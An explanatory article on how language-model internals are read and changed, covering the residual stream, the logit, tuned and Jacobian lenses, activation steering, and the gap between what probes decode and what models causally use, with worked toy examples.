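# Early decoding and activation steering: reading and changing the internal representations of language models

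## What a hidden state is and what it means to read or change one

Early decoding and activation steering are techniques for reading and changing the internal states of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Early decoding converts a hidden state from partway through the computation into a ranked list of words, which researchers use to look for steps that the finished text does not show. Activation steering adds another list of numbers to a hidden state while the model runs, to make a behaviour or a topic more or less likely in the output. Both techniques depend on the design of the transformer, the architecture of most current language models.

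### From a prompt to a prediction

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to explain these techniques to people with no training in machine learning. The model should continue the prompt with "Rome".

The model first splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, $W_E$, to get a vector, which is an ordered list of $d$ numbers. The width $d$ is a design choice, set to 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B.

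These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions in the text, but only earlier ones. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier token, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It expands the vector to a larger width, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number and reduces the result to the original width. In the example, only attention can carry information about the Colosseum to the last token, "of", where the model makes its prediction.

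Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, then, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

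where the attention term also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left[\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right].$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, also called an activation, and the running sum is the residual stream. The name and the view of the stream as a communication channel owe much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Layers affect one another only through the stream, which does no processing itself. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding its result back. What a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

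After the last layer, $L$, three steps turn the state at "of" into a prediction. Normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. In its original form it subtracts the mean of the $d$ numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned weights; many newer models skip the subtraction. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then gives every token a raw score, its logit:

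$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L).$$

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Rome", "Paris" and "Milan", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. The model runs the same steps at every position, so it also predicts what follows "The" and "is". To produce longer text, it appends a token and runs again.

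Elhage and colleagues explain why $W_U$ should not be the embedding table $W_E$ in reverse. A transformer with no layers would compute $W_U W_E$ for the current token, and the best it could do is learn which token usually comes next. Given "Barack", it should predict "Obama" rather than "Barack" again. The same direct path runs through every larger transformer, and the layers add to its output.

The layer equations omit the normalisation that most current models also apply at the input to each attention and MLP part. For a given input, it amounts to a linear map and a rescaling. In theoretical work, researchers can usually fold it into the neighbouring weights, but they cannot always ignore it when writing code. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, warns that for GPT-NeoX models the standard option for exporting hidden states returns the last one normalised and the others unnormalised. Anyone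 who reads that last vector and then changes its unnormalised version is working with two different quantities, and will see no error message.

### Two operations that a shared width allows

Every layer adds a vector to one running sum, and vectors can only be added if they have the same length. All hidden states from $h_0$ to $h_L$ therefore have $d$ numbers, so an operation that runs on one of them will also run on any other.

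We can therefore apply the output step early. The logit lens, the simplest form of early decoding, replaces $h_L$ with $h_\ell$ and computes $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as though the remaining layers had added nothing.

It also makes it possible to add a vector of one's own:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Later layers process $\alpha v$ just as they would the output of an earlier layer. By the unrolled sum, the final hidden state shifts by $\alpha v$ plus any changes in the outputs of the layers after $\ell$, which now receive a different input. Ignoring normalisation, the $\alpha v$ term raises the logits of tokens whose rows in $W_U$ point the same way as $v$. The changes in later layers' outputs have no comparably simple formula, and they also spread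 to later positions through attention.

A matching width guarantees that the arithmetic runs, but not that the result means anything. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no particular coordinate has a meaning fixed by the architecture. Whether an early layer and the output step use the same directions for the same things is an empirical question.

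Both operations are fairly recent. Barez and colleagues date the logit lens to a 2020 blog post that applied it to GPT-2. Subramani and colleagues first found steering vectors in 2022 using gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train models, and had to run a new search for each one. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed a vector directly by subtracting the hidden states for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". With that vector added, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method the same year.

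### Concepts as directions

Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" makes sense only if the difference between two hidden states can stand for a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it can: models represent concepts as directions, the length along a direction gives the intensity, and sums give combinations. As Barez and colleagues write it,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

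where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the amount of it in this particular state. A strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a model represents, a weak version only some of them. The idea is older than language models of the present kind. Turner and colleagues point to arithmetic on word vectors, which could solve analogies, and to image generators in which moving along one direction produced smiles.

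Early decoding and steering both use the hypothesis as a working assumption. A token's logit is the inner product of its row of $W_U$ with the normalised state, so it measures how far the state points in that token's direction. Steering increases one of the amounts $\alpha_i$ and, ideally, leaves the others unchanged.

However, the directions cannot all be independent. An MLP typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred units have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. If the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap, and adding one concept also adds a little of others. Researchers have also found representations that are not linear.

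### Readable information and used information

Evidence about a hidden state can be correlational or causal. Lincroft and colleagues run the logit lens on a second prompt, about the Eiffel Tower, and find that the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This is correlational evidence that the state contains information about the location. They then copy this state into the same layer of the run on the Colosseum prompt, and the model's prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This evidence is causal because changing the state changed the output.

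The copy replaced all $d$ numbers, so it doesn't show whether the readable part caused the effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that comes closer to isolating that part. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to think of a sport and then name it. A lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the hidden states and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

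Without such a test, decoding information from a hidden state shows little about whether the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three internal units. The first holds $i+j$, the second $i+j+k$ and the third $k$, and the output copies the second. One can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but setting that unit to a million would leave the output unchanged, because the output gives it a weight of zero.

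In a real language model too, a probe can predict a property well without finding a direction that changes the model's output as intended. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained linear probes, which are small separate predictors, to estimate the year of birth from its hidden states. To test a probe's direction, they took two people born in different decades, gave one person's hidden state the other's value along that direction, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years closely, but the swap left an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the years less well, but swapping along its direction reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained to make the swap work reduced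 it to 6.4.

Their explanation is short. Along any one principal direction of the data, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance with birth year, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the states along that direction, $\lambda$ the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction along which states hardly vary can receive an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. The probe then depends on differences so small that swapping them does nothing to the model.

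This failure was partly due to overfitting in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people outside the fitting set. But Emneby and colleagues found the same failure in a small transformer where the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than the penalised one even on new sequences. Testing a decoder on new data therefore does not show whether the model uses the information being decoded.

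The problem arises with truthfulness as well as birth years. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, into smaller components. The probe weighted some components heavily, and the model's answer was also sensitive to them. Deleting these reversed 13 to 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6 per cent, and deleting random ones reversed 1 per cent.

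Failed interventions also need careful interpretation, because a model may hold the same information twice. In Jiang's two-coordinate example, $h = (y, y)$ and a probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, which ruins the probe, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate without loss. If the model, like the new probe, uses the second coordinate, its output will not change, and an observer may wrongly conclude that $y$ was irrelevant. In trained models, refitted probes recovered their accuracy in every case Jiang checked. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy, compared with under 3 per cent for random deletions of the same size.

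In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets. Nesting depth was decodable from the residual stream, but deleting the depth directions barely affected accuracy. Blocking one attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the models depend on that link. The deletion result is weaker evidence that the models don't use depth, and the paper also reports further tests in which the depth and distance directions help to determine where attention goes.

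Information can also affect the output even when it is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the object vectors, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer.

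## Reading a layer with the model's own output matrix

The logit lens needs no training and nothing that the model does not already contain. A researcher runs the prompt as usual, saves the hidden state at every layer and token position, and puts each saved state through the model's own output step:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Sorting the probabilities in $q_\ell$ ranks the words for one layer at one position, and repeating the calculation over layers and positions fills a table. In Lincroft and colleagues' table, each row is a token position, each column is a layer, and each cell shows the top word. The last column should match the model's real predictions. If it doesn't, the code has a bug, perhaps because it normalises a final state that the software had already normalised.

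Lincroft and colleagues taught the method to thirteen philosophy graduate students and found that it works best on prompts where the next token is a single predictable word. One student wanted to watch the model produce a rhyme, but the model completed the first prompt with a more common word that did not rhyme, so the student had to rewrite the prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. The rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "Mars", (0, 1) for "red" and (−1, 0) for "the". The prompt is "The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun is". At its last token, the hidden state is (2, 1) after a middle layer and (1, 3) after the final layer, so the layers after the middle one add (−1, 2).

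This model uses root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For the middle state the divisor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2 + 1^2}{2}} = 1.581,$$

and the normalised state is (1.265, 0.632). The inner products of this vector with the rows of $W_U$ are the logits, and softmax divides their exponentials by the total, 3.543 + 1.882 + 0.282 = 5.707.

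| | Middle state (2, 1) | Final state (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| Normalised state | (1.265, 0.632) | (0.447, 1.342) |
| Logits: Mars, red, the | 1.265, 0.632, −1.265 | 0.447, 1.342, −0.447 |
| Exponentials | 3.543, 1.882, 0.282 | 1.564, 3.825, 0.639 |
| Probabilities | 0.62, 0.33, 0.05 | 0.26, 0.63, 0.11 |

The model answers "red", but the middle layer decodes to "Mars", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Mars is what one has to identify before giving the colour. Researchers use the lens hoping to find intermediate concepts like this one, though this example uses invented numbers that guarantee the result.

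Normalisation discards the length of the state, so (20, 10) would give exactly the same readout as (2, 1).

### Choices that change the table

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, so one can read either between layers or inside a layer, after attention has added its update and before the MLP has. Adding the second reading helps to locate which part of a layer raised a word's rank, but it doubles the number of columns in the table. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, offers both options, and its annotated source code, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (TransformerLens, 2026), explains the other settings.

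The library applies the final normalisation only if the user switches it on. It then calculates the normalisation separately for each intermediate state, as in the table above. Reusing the final state's divisor, 2.236, on the middle state would give 0.55 for "Mars" instead of 0.62, but the ranking of the words would stay the same.

Bias terms can change the order of the tokens. In its original form, normalisation ends by adding a learned vector $\beta$, which contributes $W_U\beta$ to the logits whatever the prompt. Kobayashi and colleagues reported in 2023 that in GPT-2 this contribution reflects how common each word is in the training text. Keeping it makes the lens agree with the model's output at the last layer, but dropping it shows more clearly what this particular state contributes, because the bias no longer raises the logits of common words. According to TransformerLens, both choices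 are valid, but anyone who drops the bias should first load the model with the normalisation weights folded into $W_U$, because otherwise $\beta$ stays in the calculation. Root-mean-square normalisation normally has no $\beta$, so there is usually no such term to keep or drop.

The last choice is which number to report. Probability is the most direct, but in a vocabulary of 50,000 it is close to zero for nearly every word, even the one in fiftieth place. Rank still distinguishes these words. The TransformerLens documentation tracks the token "road" after "Why did the chicken cross the" in a very small model with eight layers. With the top word ranked 0, "road" ranks 4,442 before the first layer, 382 after one layer, 1,160 after three, 78 after six, 387 after seven and 6 at the end. It rises overall, though not steadily, and is still not the model's first choice at the end.

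Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and it can be computed without choosing a word to track. It doesn't measure whether the top word is right. In the toy model, entropy rises slightly, from 1.17 bits at the middle state to 1.26 bits at the final state, while the top word changes from "Mars" to the correct answer. To compare a whole readout with the final prediction, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It is 0.39 bits between the toy model's final and middle distributions.

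### What the lens showed on GPT-2

The name comes from the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which applied the method to the largest GPT-2, a model with 48 layers. A few months earlier, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had applied much the same method to BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Kao and colleagues found that BERT's output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from any hidden layer, although it had received only the last one in training.

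nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came guesses that were wrong but of a sensible kind, and then better ones. Given "an aut", the lens first completed the word as "autoreceptor" and later as "autoregressive", which was correct. Given "model with 175", it showed "million" before settling on a comma, where the real text has "billion". By the middle layers, the word that the model would finally choose was usually near the top of the list, even if not yet first.

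GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, so before the first layer the logit lens more or less returns the input token. After one layer, the input token had disappeared from the readout, which was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, as measured by KL divergence. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from one to the other somewhere in the middle of the network.

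One plausible reason for the jump is that the model uses the same matrix to embed words and to predict them, so an unchanged embedding of "Barack" would predict a second "Barack", and such repeats are nearly always wrong. A commenter on the post added that the first layer is also where the model first uses context from earlier words.

However, the claim that GPT-2 throws the input away needed correcting. KL divergence depends on which distribution it is measured from, and when it was measured from the input, as readers suggested, the jump was still there but far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of roughly 50,000, which is low for a prediction but much higher than chance. Its rank also varied with context, so three commas in the same passage changed rank across the layers in quite different ways.

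In another test, a sentence repeated the phrase "when people say" and the model had to predict "plasma" a second time. It did, but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the later layers had preserved the token very well. The information needed for copying was evidently available throughout, though a table of top words would not have shown it. nostalgebraist guessed that the model especially preserves rare tokens, then noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit this guess.

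### Why it works, and where it fails

The architecture gives no coordinate a fixed meaning, so a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and make the lens's output meaningless, as nostalgebraist pointed out. Two features of transformers make this less likely. Each layer adds to the running sum, so whatever it doesn't change stays in the same coordinates. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

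Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found evidence for this gradual picture in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. When they removed one layer at a time, removing the first badly damaged the model's predictions, but removing any other barely affected them. They also compared each layer's update with the direction that would most quickly reduce the prediction error. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly that way in at least 95 per cent of cases. The agreement was weak, with a cosine similarity never above 0.05, but much stronger than between random vectors of that size.

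Small steps in a helpful direction do not make the early layers readable, though. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that a concept at a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. In the toy model, suppose the middle layer held the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 2), and a later layer swapped them back. The lens would give "red" a probability of 0.59. This error would be hard to notice because the readout looks sensible and agrees with the final answer.

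Belrose and colleagues documented failures in three families of open models:

- In GPT-Neo-2.7B, from the research group EleutherAI, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. This was so even with an extension by nostalgebraist that runs the model's last layer on the state before decoding it.
- In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the top word was often the input token itself in more than half the layers.
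- OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, showed the same echo.

So the input disappears immediately in GPT-2, but not in all transformers. In BLOOM, the word at the top of the list may simply be the latest input word.

Belrose and colleagues attributed the problem to several causes. In Pythia 12B, the patterns of variation in the hidden states differ more between layers that are farther apart, and they often change sharply at the final layer, which $W_U$ is built for. A few dimensions also have enough variance that they can dominate a readout, and they are not equally present at all layers.

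The lens also distorts readouts because it replaces everything the later layers would add with zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, leaving it out distorts every readout in the same way. Suppose all the toy model's middle states carried an extra (−4, 0) that later layers always removed. The state (2, 1) would reach the lens as (−2, 1), and the readout would be "the" 0.62, "red" 0.33, "Mars" 0.05. Real models have constant parts of this kind. Commenters on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a post on an online forum, found that the token embeddings of GPT-Neo 125M have an average length of 11.4 and that their mean has a length of 11, so almost all of a typical embedding is shared with the others. This offset helps explain why the lens returns the same token for every embedding in that model, whereas in GPT-2 it returns the right one.

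Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the model's own averages. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. This bias undermines the description of the table's rows as a model changing its mind. A good forecaster's revisions should not be predictable in advance, but a word the lens always underrates can be expected to rise by the last layer. A word that climbs through the layers on one prompt may therefore also climb on unrelated prompts, which is worth checking.

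The weakness in early layers persists in newer models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the logit lens as uninterpretable in earlier layers where the paper's own method, the Jacobian lens, produces meaningful words. The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens both insert a matrix between $h_\ell$ and the output step to account for the change of coordinates. The logit lens is the special case in which that matrix is the identity.

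### Reading early and stopping early

Engineers also apply the output step to middle layers to save computation. In early exit, the model stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction looks settled, and outputs that prediction. Belrose and colleagues call their own decoding "early exiting" too, but with a lens the model still runs to the end and its output does not change. An early exit is good if it matches what the full model would have produced, whereas a lens can be most informative where the two differ. If the toy model stopped at its middle layer, for example, the user would get "Mars" instead of "red".

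Early exit depends on predictions settling well before the last layer, and they seem to settle later in newer models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) compared intermediate layers with the final one in models from several generations. In Llama-2-7B the similarity rose early and smoothly, but in Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models it stayed fairly low for most layers and rose sharply near the end. They also estimated how much computation could be skipped with an accuracy loss of up to 5 per cent, using an exit rule that could look ahead to the final layer, which no real system can do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rule could skip 4.69 per cent of layers in Llama-2-7B, 0.18 per cent in Llama-3-8B and none in Qwen2-7B. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was an exception to the trend, at 7.26 per cent.

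In the same measurements, the logits at most layers of Qwen2-7B had little or even negative similarity to the final ones, but the ten most likely tokens began to overlap with the final ten in the later layers. In a lens table for a model like that, a word's rank in those later layers is a better guide than its probability.

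## Correcting for differences between layers

The logit lens misread the toy model's early state, (1, 2), giving "red" a probability of 0.59, because the state held its two numbers in exchanged order. The matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (1, 2) back into (2, 1), and the output step then gives "Mars" 0.62, as it did at the middle layer. In a real model nobody knows the right matrix in advance. The tuned lens learns one by training, while the Jacobian lens calculates one from the effects of small changes. The two can give quite different readings of the same hidden state.

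### Training one map per layer

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues gives each layer a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. The matrix accounts for changes of coordinates, and the vector supplies what the later layers add on average. For the toy states with an extra (−4, 0), $b_\ell = (4, 0)$ would correct the readout.

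Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ and leaves the model unchanged. For each token in a sample of text, the model computes its real prediction $p$, the lens computes $q_\ell$, and gradient descent reduces the average KL divergence of $q_\ell$ from $p$. Belrose and colleagues started every matrix at the identity, so each lens began as a logit lens. They ran 250 steps on $2^{18}$ tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. They kept the model's own $W_U$ at every layer because learning a new output matrix for each one took longer and often gave worse predictions. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000, a new output matrix would also have 205 million entries, compared with 17 million for $A_\ell$.

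The trained lenses predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth and had much less bias towards particular words. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA 13B further. The LLaMA lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

Because the lens is trained to match the model's own prediction and not the correct next word, learning facts that the model lacks would not improve its score. Doing the later layers' computation still can. Suppose the toy model's later layers add (−1, 2) on every prompt. Training would then give $A = P$ and $b = (-1, 2)$, which turn the early state (1, 2) into (1, 3), the exact final state. The lens would assign "red" a probability of 0.63 and score perfectly on its training objective, but it would no longer show that "Mars" was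 the top word at the early layer.

### Averaging the effects of small changes

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a slight change to an earlier hidden state would affect the final ones.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$th number of a final state changes as the $j$th number of the earlier state changes. In the toy model, raising the first number of the early state by 0.01 raises the second number of the final state by 0.01, and raising the second number raises the first by the same amount, so the Jacobian is $P$. The fixed addition of (−1, 2) doesn't affect the slopes, so the Jacobian doesn't include it. The lens therefore decodes $P(1, 2) = (2, 1)$ and shows "Mars" at 0.62.

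In a real model the slopes depend on the prompt and on the positions, so the lens uses their average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the position of the hidden state and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The slopes from a single prompt reflect both a general tendency to say a word and the concept's particular use in that prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep the general tendency.

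To compute $J_\ell$, software runs the model on a prompt and stores the hidden states. It then picks one of the $d$ numbers in the final state, sums it over all positions, and runs backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to find slopes. One backward pass gives the slope of that sum with respect to every number in every earlier hidden state. This fills one row of each layer's matrix, so $d$ passes fill every row. A state at position $t$ cannot affect earlier positions, so only position $t$ and later positions contribute to its slopes. The software averages the slopes over the positions $t$, then over prompts. The formula averages over $t'$ instead of summing, but when the prompts are equally long, this changes the matrix only by a constant factor, which normalisation removes.

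Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the next-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readout. They also tried taking medians, leaving out early hidden states or those with unusually large norms, and holding the attention weights fixed during the backward pass. These choices made little difference overall, though fixing the attention weights could increase the causal effect of the resulting directions.

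The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one direction per token at each layer. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no vector of its own without an extension of the method. The lens also has no term like $b_\ell$, so it would not remove the constant (−4, 0).

### Swapping two concepts to test a lens

Gurnee and colleagues turned "Soccer" into "Rugby" with a coordinate swap, which tests whether the model uses the concept that a lens shows. Put the lens vectors for the two tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. Then compute

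$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two entries of $c$ are the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to $h$. The operation exchanges them and leaves alone whatever part of $h$ is at right angles to both vectors.

For this, the toy model needs a second planet, so each state now has a third number, for Neptune. Negative amounts of red now mean blue. The early state becomes (1, 2, 0), with the first two numbers still exchanged, and a later layer turns it into (2, 1, 0), meaning 2 of Mars, 1 of red and 0 of Neptune. The layers after that look up a colour by adding (−1, 2, 0), as before, if there is more Mars than Neptune, and (0, −4, −1) otherwise. Without a swap, the final state is (1, 3, 0) and the answer is "red".

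A very small change to the early state does not alter which planet is ahead, so the lookup adds nothing to the slopes. The Jacobian only exchanges the first two numbers. Swapping Mars for Neptune in the early state then gives different results with different lenses:

| | J-lens vectors | Logit-lens vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mars, Neptune | (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
| Amounts $c$ before the swap | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
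| Early state after the swap | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 1) |
| After the model exchanges the numbers | (0, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Final state | (0, −3, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Answer | blue | red |

The logit lens picks out the wrong number in the early state. A swap based on the lens moves the amount of red into Neptune's place and leaves Mars where it was, so the model still answers "red".

A swap can also succeed without the model using an intermediate step. If the vector for "France" overlaps with the vector for "Paris", swapping France for China may directly change the capital the model gives. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by also swapping the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain if the concept swap works only through this overlap.

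### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts: two-step factual questions, word associations, questions in several languages, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry and misspelt words. Each prompt had a known single-token concept that the model had to work out and that was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted the concept as recovered at $k$ if it was among the lens's top $k$ words at one chosen position in any layer. Each lens's score was the area under the curve of recovery rate against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first gets 1.

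The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the readout position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is of little use there. An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, reran the six sets with its own lens and also found the J-lens ahead of the logit lens on every one. On misspelt words, the J-lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens 0.432.

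The scoring favors the logit lens in one respect. Any layer counts, so a lens that finds the concept only near the end of the model scores the same as one that finds it halfway through.

The J-lens also did better in the causal tests. On two-step questions, removing the concept's J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. In all three sizes of Claude, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors. In a set of 50 two-step questions, the J-lens swap moved the matching new answer to first place in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

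The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens is worst, and through most of the network its readout is further from the model's output than even the logit lens readout.

The toy model shows why a good predictor of the output can be a poor guide to the intermediate steps. The "Mars" readout differs from the final distribution by 0.39 bits, so training pushes the tuned lens away from it on any prompt where the lens can predict that the answer will be "red". Something similar happens in Sonnet 4.5 on a real two-step prompt with the same intermediate concept and answer. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58 per cent of the model's depth. The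 tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38 per cent onwards, although "Mars" appears further down its list at some layers.

This also explains an apparent contradiction. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a test on 60 prompts in which the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own top next token at all 11 layers tested. In the early layers, the J-lens ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens weakest on next-token agreement, so this result is not evidence against using it to find intermediate concepts.

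How much the choice of lens matters depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses' readouts, and the directions that they assign to the same token, across Sonnet 4.5:

| Depth | Agreement between the lenses |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | Readouts do not agree, and none is meaningful |
| 38–58% | J-lens begins to find intermediate concepts, logit lens mostly does not |
| 62–92% | Logit lens moves towards the J-lens, tuned lens differs from both |
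| Last few layers | All three show the next token |

In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, so without the vector $b_\ell$ its readout is almost the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions there come from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. A tuned-lens table can therefore show plausible words in the early layers that depend very little on the prompt.

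The J-lens and the logit lens can give very different readings in the middle layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a prompt that made a model represent a concept without naming it. The model wrote of "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere". At layer 42, the J-lens showed the unnamed sport at 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at around 0.001. When the same prompt was given to Huginn-0125, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, the logit lens found the right word throughout, though more weakly than the J-lens.

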